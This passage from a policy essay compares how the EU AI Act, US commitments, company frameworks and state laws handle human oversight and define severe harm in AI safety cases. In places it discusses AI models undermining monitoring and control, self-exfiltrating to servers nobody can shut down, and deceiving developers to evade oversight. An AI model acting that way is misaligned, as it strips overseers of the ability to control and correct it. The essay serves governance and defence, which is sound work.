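The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The amount of oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,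 training and authority.

The EU AI Act's high-risk category includes AI for screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. General-purpose models come under a separate chapter without Article 14's human oversight duty, although a product built on one can be high-risk. An AI developer that uses a coding agent for its own research would usually fall outside Article 14, so the Act does little about the kind of use Anthropic's sabotage analysis mainly covers.

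Neither article applied yet in December 2026. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, 2026). For the uses that the Act lists individually, such as recruitment, they now start on 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The remaining high-risk rules start in 2028, according to the Slovenian regulator (AKOS, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*). A developer writing a safety case before these duties apply cannot use the Act as grounds for assuming that a European customer oversees its system.

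In the United States, the relevant commitments apply to the developers themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House on minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a December 2026 Reuters story that The Jerusalem Post ran as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are also due to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies also set a January date for board reviews.

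These deadlines create no legal duty. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the underlying accord as "nonbinding". The standards were still to come in early December, so nobody could cite them then as evidence that a particular kind of oversight was operating. They could become useful evidence if they specify how much activity a company must monitor and require auditors to check it, but they would be much less useful if a company could comply by showing that it has a monitoring policy.

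### Audited coverage and conditions for lapse

Most of the disagreement over whether a safety case may assume oversight as designed or only as measured is about facts that an auditor could check. Anthropic publishes more about its monitoring than most companies do, but Williams and Freund note that its Risk Reports still rely largely on self-reporting. According to Anthropic's policy log, its Long-Term Benefit Trust can now approve the choice of outside reviewers. The auditors due under the White House accord could also check these facts.

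An auditor would need to count the model's activity using a source other than the monitoring system. To check a filter, for instance, the auditor could draw a random sample of exchanges from server records and see whether each one went through the filter. If 1% of exchanges were unfiltered, a sample of 299 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1% were unfiltered, the auditor would need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance. This check would take much less work than Anthropic's later search through the contractors' messages, and it could have found the gap much sooner.

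The sample would have to come from all the company's traffic. Anthropic had left the contractor platforms out of its February analysis, so an auditor who sampled only the platforms in that analysis could not have found the problem. The auditor should publish coverage separately for each kind of use, and say whether the percentage is of staff, sessions or actions. For human review, the auditor would need to test whether reviewers catch planted errors, because a record that somebody approved a change does not show that they read it.

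The developer can then turn its assumptions about oversight into conditions under which the safety case lapses. For the coding agent, the case could lapse if reviewers read less than 91% of tasks in any month, since the risk would exceed the limit at about that point. For a company like Anthropic, it could lapse if people stop reviewing most code for shared systems, a platform opens without its filters, or another major developer starts using the model at scale with weaker safeguards. Buhl and colleagues already call for an update when a developer changes the system or widens access. These conditions would extend that rule to changes in the people and companies around the system.

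Some people want to assess systems as if nobody supervised them because they worry that a capable model might undermine the oversight itself. Audits would not fully address that worry. Anthropic's August argument rests on the premise that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which it defines as the ability to intentionally undermine the mechanisms it uses to assess and control them. thezvi thinks this premise is probably true for now but will become less so, and reports that Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if it were false. Part of the evidence for the premise is that Anthropic has not observed such behaviour, which is reassuring only to the extent that its tests and monitors would have revealed it.

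A developer that can support this premise with independent tests may reasonably count measured oversight in its safety case. If it can no longer support the premise for a new model, it should stop crediting any monitoring the model might be able to undermine, even if auditors have confirmed that the monitoring covers every action.

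## Where should the line of severe harm lie?

Oversight affects how many harmful actions get through, but a safety case has to rule out only the severe ones. Developers and lawmakers disagree about which those are. Some draw the line at about 50 deaths and others nearer the collapse of global systems. Some count deaths and dollars, while others describe the harm in words. They also disagree about whether to measure the harm a model adds against a world without AI or against one that already has rival models.

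### The definitions side by side

OpenAI uses two definitions of severe harm. Its Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI chose a high threshold so that the worst risks would get enough attention, and says its other safety work covers many smaller harms. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets legal requirements in California and Europe and uses a far lower threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

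The lower figures resemble those in California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same definition. The wording in the table comes from the laws, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), and from the companies' documents.

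| Document | People | Money | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | To be tracked, a danger must also be new since about 2021, and immediate or beyond remedy |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 dead | $1 billion of property damage or losses | A single incident |
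| Anthropic, Risk Report | No figure | No figure | "Existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | No figure in its capability levels | No figure in its capability levels | "Severe" harm, and a lower grade called "significant" |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of damage to, or loss of, property | A single incident involving one of three kinds of conduct by the model |
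| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |
| EU Code of Practice | No figure | No figure | Each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk |

Other companies also mostly describe their thresholds in words. In the survey of cyber thresholds by Jackson and colleagues, Microsoft's threshold refers to "highly disruptive or destructive" attacks, the Emirati company G42's to "critical damage", and one of Meta's to "widespread economic damage". At a 2024 summit in Seoul, governments and companies set out to define when risks from frontier AI become severe. Jackson and colleagues found no set of thresholds that everyone accepts.

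If a definition's thresholds for deaths and dollars are meant to be equally bad, they imply a dollar value per person. California's definition implies $20 million for each person killed or seriously injured ($1 billion ÷ 50). If "thousands" means 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, OpenAI's higher line implies $100 million. METR has suggested defining catastrophic risk as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage, which on the same reading implies only $1 million. Probably nobody chose these values deliberately, but a hundredfold spread suggests that the two halves of a definition may not describe equally serious events.

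The legal thresholds have also changed. An earlier California Assembly committee analysis put SB 53's threshold at more than 100 people, and by September 2025 another analysis put it at more than 50. The dollar figure stayed the same, so the implied dollar value per person doubled. New York's original bill also used 100 people, according to the Kiowa County Press. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed an amended version in March 2026, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how that version replaced the old term with California's "catastrophic risk".

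### One incident, several verdicts

Suppose a few people with little training use an AI model to make and release a chemical weapon. The attack kills 60 people and causes $2 billion in property damage.

| Document | Does the incident count? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | No | Both figures are far too low |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | It exceeds both figures |
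| Anthropic, Risk Report | Probably not | It would not destabilise global systems |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | Unclear | It could be "significant" without being "severe" |
| California, SB 53 | Yes, if the model gave expert-level help and materially contributed | It exceeds both figures |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same as California, from January 2027 | Same as California |
| EU Code of Practice | Depends on the developer | The developer defines acceptable risk |

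A company could answer "no" and still guard against the danger. OpenAI's High threshold would still require safeguards for a model that helped novices make such a weapon, and Anthropic lists chemical weapons among its priority threats. But a safety case that ruled out only OpenAI's "severe harm" could be correct and still leave a considerable chance of an attack like this one.

Whether a harm meets the legal definition depends on how it happened as well as on its size. California's definition covers three kinds of conduct by a model: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; and acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft. If the 60 people died because a hacker used a model to shut down a hospital's computers, directing it at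 every step, the attack seems to fall outside the definition, because a person was supervising the model and no such weapon was involved. But if the hacker had used a jailbreak, a court might decide that the model had evaded its developer's control and that the definition therefore applied.

An honest mistake would probably not count either. If a coding agent sent out a faulty update that caused $2 billion of losses, as the CrowdStrike failure did in Britain, it would not have committed a cyberattack or a crime, or evaded anyone's control. It is also unclear how much of the loss would be "damage to, or loss of, property" rather than lost business.

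Small differences in wording can also change whether an event counts as severe harm. If the chemical attack killed 30 people, seriously injured another 25 and did $200 million of damage, it would meet California's definition because 55 people were killed or seriously hurt. OpenAI's legal document mentions deaths but not injuries, so the attack would fall below both of its figures. But OpenAI presents those figures as examples of severe harm, so it could still treat the attack as severe. A developer that wants one safety case to satisfy several documents should use the broadest wording on each point as well as the lowest number.

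### Anthropic's plain meaning

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and does not adopt any statutory definition. Anthropic addresses the specific thresholds in laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

There are good reasons for this. Legal definitions change, as California's did before the bill passed, and a company that operates in many places would have to choose among them. Legal definitions also leave out dangers that Anthropic wants to study, such as a model that quietly corrupts safety research and makes a disaster more likely years later. And a report that covered every route to 51 deaths would have less room for the threats that could kill millions. OpenAI gives much the same reason for its own high threshold.

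The drawback is that readers cannot tell how severe an attack must be for Anthropic's rating to cover it. An attack that killed 5,000 people would be one of the worst in modern history, but it might not destabilise global systems. Anthropic rates the risk from non-novel chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". One reader could take that rating to include such an attack, while another could take it to cover only much larger ones. Smaller attacks are usually more likely than larger ones, so the two readers would have quite different probabilities in mind. This adds to the uncertainty about what probability "very low" stands for.

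Separate documents can also mislead a reader who sees only one of them. A legislator might read the Risk Report and conclude that Anthropic considers a 60-death attack very unlikely, which the report does not establish. Anthropic could keep the plain meaning and fix most of this problem by stating the smallest event that each threat's rating covers. A threshold such as "at least 10,000 deaths, or the lasting loss of a major government's ability to function" would be rough, but a critic could test an argument against it.

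### What the European code leaves to the developer

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but developers of the most capable models can use it to show compliance with the EU AI Act. It concerns "systemic risk", which METR's template based on the code (2025) describes as large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. This is broader than California's definition, because fundamental rights can be harmed without anyone being killed or any property being destroyed.

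Developers who sign the code agree to identify the systemic risks from a model, analyse each one, and decide whether it is acceptable. If it is not, they must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. They decide using acceptance criteria they have written in advance and justified, including a set of risk tiers. For each tier they describe the safeguards they would need, and they estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

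The code does not fix how much risk is too much. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers decide this themselves, but that having to set the criteria beforehand stops them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. This protection is limited, because a developer can still revise its framework between releases, as long as it records what changed and why and gives the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The public might not see the change.

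The tiers also tend to describe what a model can do instead of how much harm would follow. For example, OpenAI's top tier for cyberattacks in its legal document repeats its Critical capability threshold almost word for word. That makes the tier easier to test, but the code leaves the developer to decide how much harm such a model might do and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Two companies could therefore both follow the code and accept very different risks.

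### Marginal and absolute risk

Marginal risk is the risk one system adds to what would exist without it, and absolute risk is the total. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, and an attacker who loses access to one can usually switch to another.

| Models available | Chance of a catastrophe per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Any four of the five | 0.95% |
| All five | 1% |

Each company's marginal risk is 0.05 percentage points, because withdrawing one model would lower the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.95%. All five companies would therefore meet a limit of 0.1 points on marginal risk. But the five models together have raised the chance of a catastrophe by 0.9 points. The five marginal risks add up to only 0.25 points, so most of the increase does not appear in any company's figure.

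Anthropic reports on both marginal and "absolute" risk. It measures marginal risk against other developers' systems, and estimates absolute risk by assuming that every developer has models and practices like its own. If Anthropic's safeguards are stricter than its rivals', the absolute estimate will be lower than the risk the public faces. It is still useful because it shows whether Anthropic's practices would be good enough as a standard for everyone.

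### Does comparison let risk creep upward?

Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that this could let the whole industry's standards weaken over time. A company that compares each model with its predecessor has a similar problem, because each model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If a release is acceptable whenever it adds no more than 0.05 percentage points to the existing annual risk, 20 acceptable releases could raise that risk by a full percentage point.

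Some documents prevent this with a fixed baseline. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021. For its misuse thresholds, Google measures added harm against a world without generative AI. California's law excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, its term for a broadly trained general-purpose model. A developer in California therefore cannot excuse its model's advice on chemical weapons by showing that a rival's model gives the same advice.

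However, both companies do take rivals into account when they decide whether their safeguards are good enough. Google considers what other public models can do and how well protected they are, and reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if similar models have few safeguards. It may also judge its security for a model's weights adequate because others protect similar models equally well. If every company reasoned this way, poor security at one could justify poor security at all of them.

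OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions make it less likely that safeguards will weaken unnoticed, but safeguards could still weaken gradually, because a company can stay ahead of the least careful developer while falling well below its own earlier standard.

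The reply is that refusing to release a model achieves little if equivalents are already available. In the example, a company that withdrew its model would reduce the annual risk by only 0.05 points and lose whatever good the model did. This is a fair argument about a single company's choice if the other models are equivalent. It doesn't apply to the first model with a dangerous ability, and it applies only partly when rivals are a few months behind, because a delay would give defenders those months to prepare.

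By the same figures, a common rule that made all five companies withhold their models would reduce the risk by 0.9 points, 18 times as much as one company could alone. The reply is therefore a better argument for binding every developer than for letting each one release. A company deciding what to do next needs to know its marginal risk, but a safety case that reports only that figure omits the absolute risk, which a government needs to know when deciding what to allow.

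### Harms that deaths and dollars miss

Suppose a model copies itself to servers that nobody can shut down and runs there for a year, hurting no one and causing hardly any damage. People would have lost control of it, perhaps permanently. California lists evading control as one of its three kinds of conduct, yet the risk is "catastrophic" only if it could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion of damage. The developer and the state might disagree about whether such harm was foreseeable.

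A threshold described in words can cover this case more easily. Google has a lower-grade threshold for models stealthy enough that it cannot rule out that they would significantly undermine human control. A developer could also set a measurable condition that does not depend on casualties, such as a model running for more than 24 hours on computers the developer cannot shut down. This would be at least as easy to check as the total amount of damage.

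A threshold for single incidents can miss large harms made up of many small ones. A million thefts of $2,000 each would cost $2 billion, but none of them would come near a $1 billion threshold. A prosecutor might argue that a campaign of thefts is one incident, but California's definition does not settle whether it is. Methods based on expected harm avoid this problem, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) has suggested using expected harm to set risk tiers. But, like the cyber model described earlier, these methods count a million thefts the same as one disaster of equal cost.

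Some small harms are also hard to measure in deaths or money. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves out persuasion, but the company's legal document includes "harmful manipulation", such as interference in elections. OpenAI describes its approach to this harm as exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. A manipulated election might cause no deaths and no measurable financial loss, so including it would require a different unit of harm rather than a lower line of 50 deaths instead of thousands.

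Some acts, such as the sabotage that Anthropic assesses, may do no direct harm but make a later catastrophe more likely. If sabotage raised the chance of a million deaths from 2% to 3%, it would add 10,000 expected deaths, far more than the 60 in the chemical attack, even though nobody would have died yet and perhaps nobody ever would. The weakness of counting expected deaths this way is that both percentages are guesses, so a developer could make almost any act look trivial or terrible by choosing them.

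California addresses part of this problem by requiring developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. They also include a loss of control that causes a single death or injury. A safety case could likewise set a high line for outcomes it must rule out and a much lower one for warning signs that require the argument to be reconsidered.

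### How companies scored on risk tolerance

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from the non-profit SaferAI, assessed the published frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. Each company received a percentage score on each criterion, 780 scores in all, with reasons, supporting quotations and suggestions for improvement.

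| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Highest overall (Anthropic) | 34% |
| Median overall | 18% |
| Lowest overall (Cohere) | 8% |
| An imaginary company with the best practice found on every criterion | 54% |
| Median for analysing and evaluating risk | 17% |
| Setting a risk tolerance | Below 25% for every company |

The evaluators define risk tolerance as the maximum risk a company will accept, in terms of both probability and severity. Even OpenAI scored below 25%, probably because its framework specifies how many deaths count as severe but sets no limit on their probability. Other frameworks use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without conditions that an outsider could measure. The evaluators argue that if a company stated its tolerance, outsiders could see any later weakening of it.

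The scores need some caution because the evaluators checked whether a framework contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it. They acknowledge that scoring involved subjective judgement, and they marked against an ideal from an earlier proposal that three of them had helped to write. A company that declined to state a limit because it doubts anyone can estimate the probability of a catastrophe would also score badly, even if it had thought carefully about the decision. Anthropic and Google have since issued new versions of their frameworks. Still, the finding on risk tolerance is easy to check by reading the documents, and the newer Anthropic and Google definitions in the table above contain no figures either.

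### What evidence could settle

Research could answer some of the questions behind this disagreement, such as whether attackers switch to another model when they lose access to the first. Companies could study this by sharing information about banned accounts, or by checking whether misuse of other models rises after one company tightens its filters. If few attackers switched, each company's marginal risk would be much closer to the full harm its model does, and the argument from equivalent models would be much weaker.

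How much the position of the line matters also depends on whether smaller and larger disasters happen in the same ways. If most routes to 5,000 deaths pass through events that could kill 50, a safety case that rules out the smaller event will largely cover the larger one, and the line's position will matter less. If the largest disasters mostly involve different threats, such as loss of control or new diseases, developers will need a separate argument for each level of severity.

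Developers can also publish risk estimates for several lines, which makes the choice of any one line less important. A company might give rough upper bounds on the chances of events that kill more than 50 people, more than 1,000, and more than a million. California could then apply its own line, OpenAI could apply its higher one, and readers who preferred a third could check the system against that. The estimates would be uncertain, but the company would no longer be choosing the line for everyone else.

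No evidence can show how many deaths are too many, how much financial loss is as bad as a death, or whether one disaster that kills 1,000 people is worse than 1,000 accidents that kill one each. California's legislators changed their harm threshold from 100 people to 50, and no test of an AI model could have determined which number was right. The law now requires a yearly review of which models and developers it should cover, but not of the harm threshold. In Europe, each developer chooses its own criteria. Most of the people who would be hurt in a catastrophe have no say in a company's framework, so a legislature or regulator should set a minimum standard, and companies can then adopt stricter ones.
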